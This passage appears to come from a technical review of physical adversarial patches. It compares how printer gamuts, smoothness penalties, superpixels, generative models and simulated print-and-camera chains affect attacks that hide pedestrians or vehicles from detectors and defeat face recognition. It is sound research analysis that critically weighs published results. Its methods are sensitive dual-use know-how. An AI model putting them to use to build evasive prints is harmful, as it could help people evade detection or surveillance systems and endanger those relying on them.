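The weight on the penalty is often small, but as with total variation, its effect depends on whether the program sums the penalty over the texels or averages it. If a patch has 300 × 300 texels, each 0.1 from the nearest printable colour, the summed penalty is 9,000. At a weight of 0.01, that adds 90 to the loss, far more than any confidence score. Averaging adds only 0.001, which has almost no effect on the optimisation. Na and colleagues average, but they give the penalty a weight of 1.0, compared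 with 3.0 for the attack term, so it probably has some influence. At any weight, the optimiser can still keep an unprintable colour if it improves the attack enough.

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) followed Sharif and colleagues' procedure with their own equipment. They printed a palette, photographed it with a phone, reduced it to 30 colours, and used the nearest-colour penalty with a weight of 0.01. They then printed three 30 cm wide patches on white cotton T-shirts and compared the hues in the file with those in a photograph of the shirt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete mismatch, the patches scored 0.82, 0.83 and 0.82.

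Tan and colleagues' test can't establish their conclusion that the penalty greatly reduced the loss of colour, because they optimised all three of these patches with it and printed no others. A patch made without the penalty might have scored just as well. Hue is also a lenient measure. It distinguishes red from green but ignores how vivid or dark a colour is, so a print could lose half its saturation and still match perfectly. The comparison also measured only how much of each hue was present, not where it was.

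### A measured gamut as a strict limit

Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours their printer could produce and restricted the optimiser to them. Sharif and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues, had also photographed printed palettes and used them in the loss. Shrestha and colleagues understate this earlier work when they write that, as far as they know, nobody had previously measured the actual printer's gamut and imposed it during optimisation. Their work adds the strict limit and a controlled test of how it affects the attack.

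They printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they planned to use, then scanned it. Square markers in the corners let software straighten the scan before measuring each colour. The median error was 14.4 ΔE00, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9.

Most of the colour lost in printing was saturation. CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human vision, describes a colour by its lightness, hue and chroma (distance from grey). Average chroma fell by 46%, from 60.1 in the requested colours to 32.7 in the printed ones. An optimiser that assumes the full RGB range therefore uses colours nearly twice as vivid as the printer can reproduce.

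At each step, their program replaces every colour in the patch with the nearest one from a short palette, which the paper calls the ink set. These "inks" are finished printed colours, not the contents of the cartridges. The replacement guarantees a printable patch but makes the search harder. A small change to a colour usually leaves it nearest to the same ink, so the true gradient through this step is zero. The program therefore passes the gradient back as if no replacement had happened.

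An extra loss term draws colours towards the palette before the replacement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ink}}=\frac{1}{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[-\beta\log\sum_k e^{-\Delta E_{00}(p(u),\,c_k)/\beta}\Big]$$

Here $p(u)$ is the patch's colour at position $u$, $c_k$ is one of the inks, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant that sets the scale. The expression inside the brackets is a soft version of the distance to the nearest ink. Every ink contributes to its gradient, with a weight proportional to $e^{-\Delta E_{00}/\beta}$, whereas an ordinary minimum gives a gradient towards the nearest ink alone.

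With their setting of $\beta=0.25$, the sharing is very limited. Two equally distant inks each supply half the pull, but at distances of 5.00 and 5.25 the shares are 73% and 27%, and at 5 and 6 the nearer ink supplies 98%. The soft version therefore matters mainly when a colour lies almost exactly between two inks, where it avoids an abrupt jump in the gradient. It won't help a colour reach a more useful ink on the other side of the palette.

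Shrestha and colleagues also tried giving each region of the patch a separate score for every ink, so that the optimiser could compare the inks directly. On four fixed images, the resulting attack removed 28.2% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, compared with 19.5% before. On new images the gain disappeared, with success rates of 13.9% and 13.6%.

Against another segmentation model, UPerNet with a Swin-T transformer, the original method had a success rate of 0.5%, barely above the 0.3% of an unoptimised decal. Changing both the attack loss and the way the patch represented its colours raised the rate to 5.9%. A weak result with a restricted palette can therefore come from a poor search, even when the colours would allow a stronger attack.

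### Two patches that differ only in their colours

To test how the measured colours affect the attack, Shrestha and colleagues optimised patches with two palettes. One came from an evenly spaced grid of RGB colours, as is common in attack software, and the other from the printed chart. All 17 other recorded settings were the same, including patch size, number of steps and the two models used in the optimisation. They ran each version from three random seeds and tested the patches in simulation on 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used in the optimisation.

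The table gives success rates averaged over the three seeds. The plain decal column shows how often an unoptimised design of the same size made the model fail. The last column shows whether every run with one palette beat every run with the other.

| Model | Plain decal | RGB grid | Measured gamut | Difference, points | Runs fully separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | Yes |
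| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | Yes |
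| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | No |

The first six models are segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. The measured gamut made the attack stronger on three of them and had no clear effect on the other three. It clearly weakened the attack on CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that segments whatever a text prompt names. The last four models are detectors, and the RGB grid gave a reliably stronger attack on two of them.

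The measured palette can outperform the grid, even though it is duller, because both are short lists of colours and the measured list contains some that the grid lacks.

The results from one seed would have been misleading. In the first run, the measured gamut did better on all six fixed-class segmentation models, but after repeats it was clearly better on only three. Even three seeds are few. If the palette made no difference, the runs would still separate completely about one time in ten. Seven of the twelve comparisons showed a clear separation, far more than expected by chance, although the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same six patches.

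The effect sizes also call for some caution. DeepLabv3, which shows the largest gain, found only 27% of the vehicles when no patch was applied, so its success rate covers a minority of the test views. On the detectors, both patches barely beat the plain decal, and the choice of palette hardly matters when the attack is so weak.

The simulation also let the grid patch keep colours that the printer can't make. Half of its colours were at least 8.0 ΔE00 from the nearest printable one, whereas the measured patch used only printable colours. Printing would therefore change the grid patch more, and its lead on CLIPSeg might shrink once both patches were printed. Shrestha and colleagues printed only the measured patch, so they couldn't check this.

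### Saturation, number of colours and hue

One explanation for the gains is that a printable palette is smaller and less vivid, which might keep the optimiser from adding detail that the camera loses anyway. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0. They changed only the palette, starting with the eight colours their program had reduced the printed chart to.

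To vary saturation, they scaled the chroma and kept the lightness, hue and number of colours fixed. Their program had to clip some colours to the RGB range, so the table gives each palette's average chroma after clipping.

| Average chroma | 16.4 | 32.8 (measured gamut) | 47.7 | 58.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10.3% | 15.1% | 14.6% | 14.2% |

Very dull colours weakened the attack. Raising saturation above the printer's own level made no difference, even with the most vivid palette, which was more saturated than the RGB grid (54.6). So low saturation can't explain why the measured gamut was better.

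They then took between 3 and 32 colours from the chart while keeping the average chroma almost constant.

| Number of colours | 3 | 5 | 8 (measured gamut) | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 11.0% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 12.6% |

These rates show no trend, so having fewer colours to choose from doesn't explain the gain either. Changing the number of colours taken from the chart also changes which colours are included, and that may account for some of the variation.

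Finally, they kept eight colours with the measured lightness and chroma but drew each hue at random. Three such palettes gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, a spread about three times that between seeds with the palette unchanged. Clipping left small differences in chroma between these palettes, but the palette with the highest success rate had the lowest chroma, so chroma doesn't explain their order. The choice of hues seems to matter more than the number of colours or how vivid they are.

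Researchers don't yet know why some hues suit an attack better. The patch may need colours the model associates with particular objects. Na and colleagues optimised 63 patches to make a shop's detector mistake one snack for another, using three starting patterns for each of 21 target products. The patches for each product converged on similar colours and shapes regardless of the starting pattern, and the colours resembled the product's own. A printer that couldn't reproduce those colours would presumably weaken such a patch.

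However, the link between colour and success was weak. Na and colleagues used ten measures of colour similarity to compare patches with products, and only one correlated positively with the success rate, at 0.28. Their patches imitate a chosen product, whereas those of Shrestha and colleagues hide a vehicle, so the same explanation may not apply to both.

In the palette experiment, Shrestha and colleagues optimised each palette only once and tested it on a single model. They estimate that differences below about 4 percentage points could be due to the random seed, so only the very dull palette and the spread among the random hues are clear effects. The measured gamut beat all three random palettes, but a fourth random palette would also do so a quarter of the time. They suggest testing many more random palettes, each with several seeds, to find out whether the printer's colours are unusually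 good for the attack or this printer just happened to have a favourable set.

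## Can coarse or natural-looking structure be built into the patch?

Penalties discourage roughness and unprintable colours, but the attack term can outweigh them. A restriction prevents the optimiser from producing certain patches, however well they would attack. Shrestha and colleagues restricted colour by using a short palette. Attackers can also restrict the layout by building the patch from large regions or making it resemble an ordinary picture.

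Many of these methods no longer optimise the texels directly. The attacker writes the patch as $p=g(z)$, where $z$ is a shorter list of numbers and $g$ is a fixed procedure that turns them into a patch. The chain rule then gives the gradient for $z$:

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}=J_g^{\top}\,\nabla_p\mathcal{L}$$

The matrix $J_g$ contains the rate at which each texel changes with each number in $z$. If $g$ enlarges an image of 64 × 64 texels to 256 × 256, for example, $z$ has 12,288 numbers instead of 196,608. Each number in $z$ then combines the gradients of neighbouring texels, so contributions of opposite sign largely cancel instead of producing noise.

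### Optimising a small patch and enlarging it

Wei, Guo and colleagues used this idea in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) for stickers that stop a face-recognition model from identifying the wearer. The patch was only 25 × 30 texels. For the printed version, at every step they shrank the pattern to half its size and enlarged it again with bilinear interpolation, which computes each texel as a weighted average of the nearest texels in the shrunken pattern.

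A checkerboard of single texels averages to uniform grey when it shrinks. Stripes two texels wide can survive, but bilinear interpolation usually halves their contrast. If each step starts from the enlarged pattern, as the description suggests, this loss repeats throughout the optimisation. Detail this fine then lasts only as long as the attack gradient keeps restoring it, while broad shapes lose little.

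Wei and colleagues wanted smoother patterns mainly because people can't place a sticker on a face with pixel accuracy. In digital tests, moving the patch by 5 pixels reduced its success rate from 96.7% to 79.2% against the model FaceNet, and from 72.1% to 53.1% against ArcFace50. They didn't report the same test for patches made without the resizing, so it is unclear how much the resizing helped.

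They also tried total variation and reported, without giving figures, that it worked less well than resizing. One possible reason is that total variation does not smooth sharp edges. When a sharp edge moves by a pixel, the pixels along it change completely, whereas those along a soft edge change only slightly.

On photo paper, the patches prevented recognition of frontal faces in 100% of video frames with FaceNet, 75% with ArcFace34, 62% with CosFace50 and 33% with a commercial service. Wei and colleagues chose patterns that had already worked digitally, and they did not print any patches made without the resizing for comparison. Their tests therefore show that a coarse patch can work on paper, but not that it works because it is coarse.

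### Superpixels that change during optimisation

Enlarging a small image ties the patch to a regular grid. The superpixels of Bagley and colleagues can have irregular shapes, which change as the optimisation proceeds. They form them with an algorithm called simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC), which assigns each texel to one of $K$ groups according to its position and colour. The distance between a texel and the centre of a group is

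$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the distance in colour and $\omega$ the weight given to position. SLIC alternates between assigning texels to the closest centres and recomputing each centre as the average of its group. The program then gives every texel in a group the group's average colour, and the detector receives only this simplified patch.

Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before the optimisation, and kept the resulting regions. Bagley and colleagues run it at every step, so they need a gradient that passes through the clustering. They get one from the implicit function theorem. Once the clustering has settled, the derivative of its error with respect to the centres, $F$, is zero. If the texels $x$ change slightly, the centres $\mu$ must shift to keep it at zero:

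$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x}=-\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

They assume that a small change doesn't move a texel into another group. The formula then reduces to the derivative of an average, so changing one texel in a group of $n$ changes the group's colour by $1/n$ as much. The gradient that reaches texel $i$ is the average over its group $S$:

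$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_i}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat c_k}$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the texel before clustering and $\hat c_k$ is the colour the detector receives. This gradient treats the borders as fixed, so it can't show whether moving a border would help the attack. The borders move when SLIC regroups the texels after their colours change. For instance, a texel at the edge of a red region may become closer in colour to the neighbouring orange region.

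Bagley and colleagues checked the gradient by optimising one picture until its clustered version matched another. The clustered version did match, but the unclustered one kept traces of the original picture. An averaged gradient should leave such traces, because it doesn't act on the differences within a group.

### How well superpixel patches attack

The table gives the average precision of the detector YOLOv2 on pictures of pedestrians, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The precision without a patch is 100% because Bagley and colleagues used the detector's own results on unpatched pictures as the correct answers.

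| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 92.2% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 25.0% |
| Same method, without the non-printability score | 44.6% |
| Clustered only after optimisation | 30.6% |
| 4,000 superpixels | 22.2% |
| 3,600 superpixels | 16.3% |

Clustering a finished patch didn't help, so the optimiser has to work with the regions from the start. The superpixel patches' advantage over the patch of Thys and colleagues is less certain. The two superpixel patches differ only in the number of regions but are 6 points apart, about twice the gap between the weaker one and the patch of Thys and colleagues. Bagley and colleagues also tried 36 numbers of superpixels, and choosing from so many patches makes it easier to find a strong one.

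The result without the non-printability score is odd, because a penalty on unprintable colours shouldn't strengthen a purely digital attack unless it happens to help the search. Bagley and colleagues conclude only that leaving the score out brings no benefit. They trained the patch without the score themselves, but the patch with the score appears to be the one Thys and colleagues published, so differences in training may account for much of the gap. In that case, 44.6% is the fairer baseline for the superpixel patches, which were also optimised without the score, and the gain from superpixels is much larger than a comparison with the published patch suggests.

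The attack was ineffective with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, improved steeply at around 1,000, and then stayed level up to 4,000. A patch with 1,000 superpixels has about 32 across each side, so each would measure about 13 mm on a print 40 cm wide. That is close to the 12 mm stripes left in a patch that keeps only the lowest eighth of its frequencies, the limit at which whole-image attacks still succeeded every time. A patch doesn't seem to need finer regions than that, at least in the image file and against YOLOv2. The weight on position, $\omega$, made no clear difference.

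Larger regions should also suit a distant camera better. On the 2 m roof patch that Shrestha and colleagues photographed from the air in simulation, 1,000 superpixels would each be about 6 cm wide, slightly more than one image pixel. With 3,600, each would be about 3 cm wide, so the camera would mix neighbouring colours.

### Testing with a screen and cardboard cut-outs

Bagley and colleagues compared patches in the physical world by displaying them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. This let them change the patch without altering its position, the pose or the lighting. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they averaged the highest detection score from each frame, and they used a black screen and random noise as controls.

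At most distances and angles, the superpixel patches lowered the scores more than Thys and colleagues' patch did, but the results jumped sharply between neighbouring distances. All the patches tended to weaken at longer distances, where the detector also became less confident about the cut-outs without an optimised patch.

The method controls conditions that usually vary between physical tests, but it leaves out ink and paper, so it doesn't test whether superpixels survive printing. Bagley and colleagues tested only the patches with 3,600 and 4,000 superpixels this way, so it is unclear whether 1,000 would have done better at long range. Attacks on detectors not used in the optimisation worked fairly well in the image file for some models, but Bagley and colleagues didn't report the results on the screen because the attacks were too weak.

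### Camouflage made from tiles

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) restricts both layout and colour to make clothing that hides its wearer from detectors. The camouflage pattern is assembled from tiles that use a short list of colours. The optimiser chooses which tile goes in each cell of a grid. It can also shift and resize the coloured regions in each tile and adjust how sharp and how wavy their borders are.

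Choosing a tile is an all-or-nothing decision with no useful gradient. The program therefore keeps a score for every tile in every cell, adds random noise to the scores, and places the tile with the highest result. It computes the gradient as if it had placed a weighted mixture of all the tiles, similar to the way Shrestha and colleagues passed gradients through their choice of inks.

The method still needs three penalties, which discourage colour jumps where tiles meet, favour tiles with matching edges, and keep the optimiser from using only a few tiles. In digital tests the patterns reached an average attack success rate of 86.2%, compared with 12.6% for the patch of Thys and colleagues. That gap can't come from the tiles alone, because the camouflage covers a T-shirt and trousers while the patch covers only part of the body. The colours come from a camouflage palette, which makes the clothes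 look ordinary but doesn't guarantee that a given printer can reproduce those colours.

### Staying close to a real picture

Another way to restrict a patch is to start from a real picture and limit how much each pixel can change. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a version called VRAP, which pastes a small picture into a photograph and changes the picture step by step to mislead a classifier. Each pixel value stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so the result can pass for an ordinary logo or scrawl.

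With a limit of $\epsilon=16$ (apparently on the usual 0 to 255 scale) and patches with a relative size of 0.3, VRAP succeeded on more than 90% of images for all four classifiers. On VGG-16 it succeeded on every image, and on more than 95% with a limit of 8. An attack counted as a success only if the model still classified the image correctly with the unaltered picture in the patch's place, so covering part of the scene can't explain these rates. However, VRAP optimises a separate patch for each image, which is much easier than making a universal patch.

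Success fell as $\epsilon$ became smaller, though the loss was slight for VGG-16 when $\epsilon$ was 8 or more. Printing is the bigger concern. The restriction limits the size of each change but not its spatial frequency, so it allows a faint checkerboard of single texels. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 brightness levels, more than the entire change VRAP permits.

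Wang and Wang acknowledge that imperceptible changes are hard to print and add two measures against this. One changes the brightness and contrast of the patch through

$$G(\delta)=\lambda\,\delta^{\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the patch. At each step they adjust $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to weaken the attack, then improve the patch under those conditions. The other measure is total variation. Their published formula adds it to a quantity that the attack maximises, which would reward roughness, so either the formula has a sign error or the program did the opposite of what they intended.

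In a test of printed patches, the classifier recognised a water bottle, a roll of toilet paper and a computer mouse when each was beside the original picture, but failed on all three when they were beside the altered one. A faint change can therefore survive a photo printer, but three objects are too few to estimate how often.

*DAP* (2023) uses a penalty to keep a patch close to a chosen picture. For a patch $P$ and a picture $N$, each with $n$ values, it is

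$$L_{\text{sim}}=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}|P_{i,j}-N_{i,j}|\Big)^2$$

The detection term can outweigh this penalty, especially when the patch makes large changes in a small area. If a tenth of the values change from black to full brightness and the rest match the picture, the average difference is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. With *DAP*'s weight of 4, this adds only 0.04 to the loss, while the detection term can be close to 1. VRAP's limit would rule out such a patch.

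### Searching the outputs of an image generator

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. They left the generator unchanged and optimised only its input, so every patch was a picture the generator could produce. When they used BigGAN to generate dogs, they optimised 120 input numbers instead of the patch's 49,152 values.

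The generator can still produce unnatural pictures if its input is far from the values used in training. Those values came from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all were between −3 and 3. Hu and colleagues clipped each number to ±50 by default, a very loose limit. *DAP* repeated the method against YOLOv3 with limits of 1, 50 and 100, and the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 52.8%, 47.6% and 49.7%, respectively. Patches looked more natural at lower limits, but the attack was weaker at a limit of 1, with mAP about 5 points higher than at 50.

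Hu and colleagues also added a total variation term with a weight of 0.1. In a survey of 24 people, two of their patches looked natural to 67% and 75% of respondents, respectively, compared with 8% for the patch of Thys and colleagues. In a second survey, everyone called a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5% called a generated patch natural.

Later attacks use diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion to Confusion* starts from a picture of, say, a dog, adds noise to it, and optimises the noisy version so that the cleaned-up picture fools a detector. Adding too little noise gives poor pictures, while adding too much makes the gradient vanish, so the picture looks good but the optimisation has no effect on it. The method works best with about half the full amount of noise.

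The table compares both approaches with the unrestricted patch of Thys and colleagues on the same pedestrian pictures. The figures are mAP, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Detector | Grey square | Unrestricted patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
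| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 12.9% | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 23.9% |

All the patches did far better than a grey square. The unrestricted patch beat the GAN patches on every detector, even though Thys and colleagues had optimised it only on YOLOv2. Each GAN and diffusion patch was optimised on the detector it attacked, so only the YOLOv2 row is a fair comparison. On the other detectors, an unrestricted patch optimised for that model would probably have done even better, so the table understates how much effectiveness a patch loses by looking natural.

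These figures aren't comparable with those of Bagley and colleagues, who measured 25% for the same unrestricted patch against the same detector. Patch size and how the program pastes the patch can evidently affect the results more than the choice of method.

Hu and colleagues argue that a detector learns to ignore the variation in natural pictures, so a natural-looking patch must be weaker. In their comparison of five patches, the ones people ranked as less natural attacked better, which fits this argument. But a search over 120 numbers would probably produce a weaker patch than a search over 49,152, however natural the patches looked, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

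Using a generator doesn't guarantee a natural-looking patch. *Diffusion to Confusion* normally guides the image with a text description. When it dropped the description during optimisation, the patch lost its natural look but was no stronger, with YOLOv4-tiny's mAP at about 8% in both cases.

In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) let the attacker choose the starting picture. They convert it into the compressed representation that a diffusion model uses, add noise up to the halfway point, change each number there by at most 0.5, and then let the model finish the picture. They report attacks at least as strong as those of the best unnatural patches. Using the finished patch as the starting picture for another round makes the attack stronger, but the 0.5 limit resets each round, so the patch drifts further from the original picture.

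The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) compares four diffusion-based attacks on detectors, including *BadPatch*. It mentions printability for only one of the attacks, which optimises over random transformations.

### Natural-looking patches on paper and cloth

A patch can look natural without being smooth or printable. A photograph of gravel looks natural but is full of fine detail. A sunset is natural and smooth, but its oranges may lie outside a printer's gamut. A black and white checkerboard of single texels uses two colours that printers reproduce well, but it is neither natural nor smooth. Using a generator trained on photographs makes noise less likely, but it doesn't account for which colours the attacker's printer can reproduce.

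The GAN patches seem fairly coarse. Hu and colleagues tested a patch against YOLOv4-tiny under simulated changes that the optimisation had not included. Blur raised the mAP only from 8.7% to 12.9%, so most of the attack's effect doesn't depend on the finest detail. Changes in position and angle weakened the attack more. The mAP was 26.3% when the patch tilted away from the camera, 30.2% when it shifted and 63.4% with all the changes together, which is about the same as for an untransformed grey square.

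Including all those changes in the optimisation barely helped, giving 60.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator's range is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the changes at once. If so, restricting the patch to natural-looking images also makes it harder to prepare for real scenes.

Their printed patches nevertheless worked. They put a 40 × 30 cm patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer beside someone in an ordinary shirt, about 2 m from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the patch wearer in only 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway and about 44% outdoors. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), they used an office printer, commercial heat transfer and a webcam, so the result didn't depend on special equipment.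 They didn't test a shirt with an unoptimised picture of the same size, so part of the effect may come from having any large print on the chest.

*DAP* had less success with a printed GAN patch. Against YOLOv3-tiny, the patch hid a person in 30% of cases on flat paper and 20% on crumpled paper, although the detector's mAP was only 10% when the patch was applied digitally. *DAP*'s own patch, which was optimised with simulated creases, hid a person in 75% and 65% of cases, respectively. Both patches look natural, so appearance doesn't explain the gap.

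Patch size might explain some of the difference. *DAP* reports an mAP of 6.5% for its patch, which is the figure for a scale of 0.6 in its size comparison. At a scale of 0.5, which it treats as equal to that of Hu and colleagues, the mAP was 15.4%, so its patch was less effective than the GAN patch.

The natural-looking cup patch of Biton and colleagues also came from the method of Hu and colleagues. It cut Faster R-CNN's confidence to 0.4 in the image file but had no effect once printed. Of the detectors tested in the image file, Faster R-CNN was the one the GAN patches affected least, so even a small loss of effect in printing may have been enough to defeat this attack. A natural appearance also doesn't protect a patch from wrong printed colours or camera noise.

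## Can including the printer and camera in the optimisation replace the penalties?

Smoothness and colour penalties discourage patterns that printers and cameras reproduce badly. An attacker can instead simulate printing and photographing during the optimisation, so that the model receives the patch roughly as it will look in a photograph. Details that either step would remove then no longer lower the attack loss, so the gradient no longer moves the patch towards them. *TRAP*'s colour network does this, but only for colour.

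### How random shifts smooth a patch

Ordinary EOT can smooth a patch even though its loss contains no smoothness term. Suppose each texel covers one image pixel, and the attacker shifts the patch sideways by a whole number of pixels from −3 to 3, all equally likely. Suppose also that the model's gradient $g$ is fixed, meaning that its value at a given image pixel doesn't depend on where the patch lies or what it looks like. Over many draws, a texel at position $x$ lands on seven neighbouring pixels, so its average gradient is

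$$\bar g(x)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=-3}^{3} g(x+k)$$

This blurs the gradient over seven pixels. If part of the gradient is a stripe pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels, the blur multiplies its strength by

$$H(P)=\frac{|\sin(7\pi/P)|}{7\,\sin(\pi/P)}$$

With a period of two pixels, the seven terms alternate between plus and minus, so six of them cancel and one seventh of the strength remains. A period of 14 pixels keeps 64%, and a period of 28 keeps about 90% because the seven values differ little.

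Suppose the gradient combines two-pixel stripes of strength 1 with 28-pixel stripes of peak strength 0.5. Without the shifts, the fine stripes determine the gradient's sign at every texel, so the patch fills with fine stripes. Averaging over the shifts reduces the fine stripes' strength to 0.14 and the broad stripes' peak strength to 0.45, so the broad stripes determine the sign over about four fifths of the patch.

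In the remaining fifth, where the broad stripes are close to zero, the fine stripes still determine the sign. Their gradient is weak, but nothing opposes it, so in the linear model those texels keep moving until clipping stops them. Total variation adds a penalty that can cancel such a weak gradient completely. It also removes speckle left from a random starting pattern, which EOT doesn't change where the average gradient is zero.

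The one-seventh figure doesn't carry over to real networks, because their gradients aren't fixed. A convolutional layer applies the same kernel everywhere, so a kernel that detects fine stripes will detect them wherever the patch lies. When the patch moves by a pixel, much of the gradient moves with it, so the contributions from different draws add up instead of cancelling. If the network's response followed the patch exactly, random shifts wouldn't smooth the patch at all. Shifts average out only the part of the gradient tied to fixed image positions, such as the checkerboard from strides and pooling. The gradient also changes during the optimisation, as the patch's new colours activate different parts of the network.

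Random shrinking and blurring are more dependable, because they remove fine detail before the image reaches the model. But when Woo and Lee optimised their strips at random sizes and rotations, the strips made without a total variation penalty had less than half the effect of the best smoothed version. EOT didn't replace the penalty in their case, although a longer optimisation might have narrowed the gap.

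### Random errors in colour and lighting

Athalye and colleagues, who introduced EOT in 2017, also used it to handle printing errors. The colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so a fixed correction like the colour map of Sharif and colleagues might not have suited the next print. They instead simulated random errors, multiplying each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifting it up or down by as much as 0.15. They also varied the brightness between half and double and added camera noise.

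"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a printed baseball as well as the turtle. The classifier labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and mislabelled it in some other way in 31. The method used neither total variation nor a list of printable colours, so an attack can survive printing without those penalties. However, its loss penalised visible changes to the object's original colours, which probably kept out much of the noise that an unconstrained patch would contain.

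If the optimisation models the printer with random errors, the attacker doesn't have to measure the printer, but the attack has to work under all of those errors. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, and they expected that a finer model of the printer's gamut would have allowed smaller changes. A patch has little room for larger changes, so the attack may be weaker instead.

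Random channel errors also differ from the errors a printer makes. A printer may turn two different greens into the same dull green, but multiplying the whole green channel by 0.8 darkens both and keeps them different. The random errors are also centred on the colours in the file, while a real printer can shift all the colours in the same direction. For example, the printer that Shrestha and colleagues measured removed nearly half the chroma on average.

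Their own simulation, which they call a print chain, is closer to a real printer. With it, the full pasting formula is

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\odot x+\alpha\odot C\big(T(\Pi(p))\big)$$

The step $\Pi$ blurs the patch and restricts its colours to the palette, $T$ places the patch on the vehicle's roof, and $C$ is the print chain. At every iteration of the optimisation, the print chain limits the colours to the available inks and draws new random values for the inks' response, the material's reflectance, the gloss and the lighting.

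These effects change the patch's colours but don't mix neighbouring texels, so the print chain can't replace a smoothness penalty. Shrestha and colleagues handled fine detail with the separate blur and their edge-aware smoothness term. They also kept several colour penalties, including the non-printability score, at a weight of 0.02. They didn't test the print chain's contribution separately. Of the patches they optimised without it, the universal ones also lacked the other constraints, and the constrained ones were each fitted to a single frame.

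Their physical test can't settle the matter either. They put printed decals on two die-cast vehicles, and the detector RetinaNet still found the vehicle in all 21 photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 13%. In simulation, the measured-gamut patches fooled RetinaNet only about 5% of the time, so 21 photographs would probably have shown one success at most, however good the print chain was.

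### Fitting the simulation to photographs

Widening the random ranges to cover an unknown printer and camera can make a patch less effective. Cheng, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), with patches printed at 72 × 50 cm and held by people standing 3.5 to 41 m from the camera. With the usual random colour changes and noise, the patch hid the person from YOLOv5 in 22% of cases, averaged over seven distances. The rate fell to 10% when they made these random effects three times as strong, and to 8% at ten times. A pattern of random coloured blocks reached 5%.

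One likely reason is that distance mainly blurs a patch, and stronger colour errors and noise make the optimisation harder without simulating that blur.

Cheng and colleagues then built a simulation with only 15 adjustable parameters and fitted it to real photographs. The first part models haze, which shifts an object's colours towards the colour of the sky:

$$I_d=I\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

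Here $I$ is the image seen close up, $d$ the distance, $S$ the sky's colour and $\beta$ a rate that depends on how clear the air is. The second part averages the light over a small circle to model the camera's anti-aliasing filter, then over a square to model the sensor's pixels. Both areas cover more of the patch as the distance grows. The last part applies common camera adjustments, such as sharpening and contrast changes.

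To set the simulation's parameters, they printed 45 images and photographed them at seven distances on five days. On new images, the simulation's error stayed at about 0.11 from 4 to 40 m, while the error from only shrinking the image rose from 0.11 to 0.16. They also trained a separate neural network for each distance, and its error rose in the same way. With so few photographs, a small model based on how cameras work evidently worked better than flexible neural networks.

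Adding the fitted simulation to the optimisation raised the patch's average success rate from 22% to 65%. A further change, which favoured broad shapes for long distances and fine texture for short ones, raised it to 74%. The final patch also reached 68% and 72% with the cameras of two other phones, so the simulation was useful beyond the phone used in the main tests.

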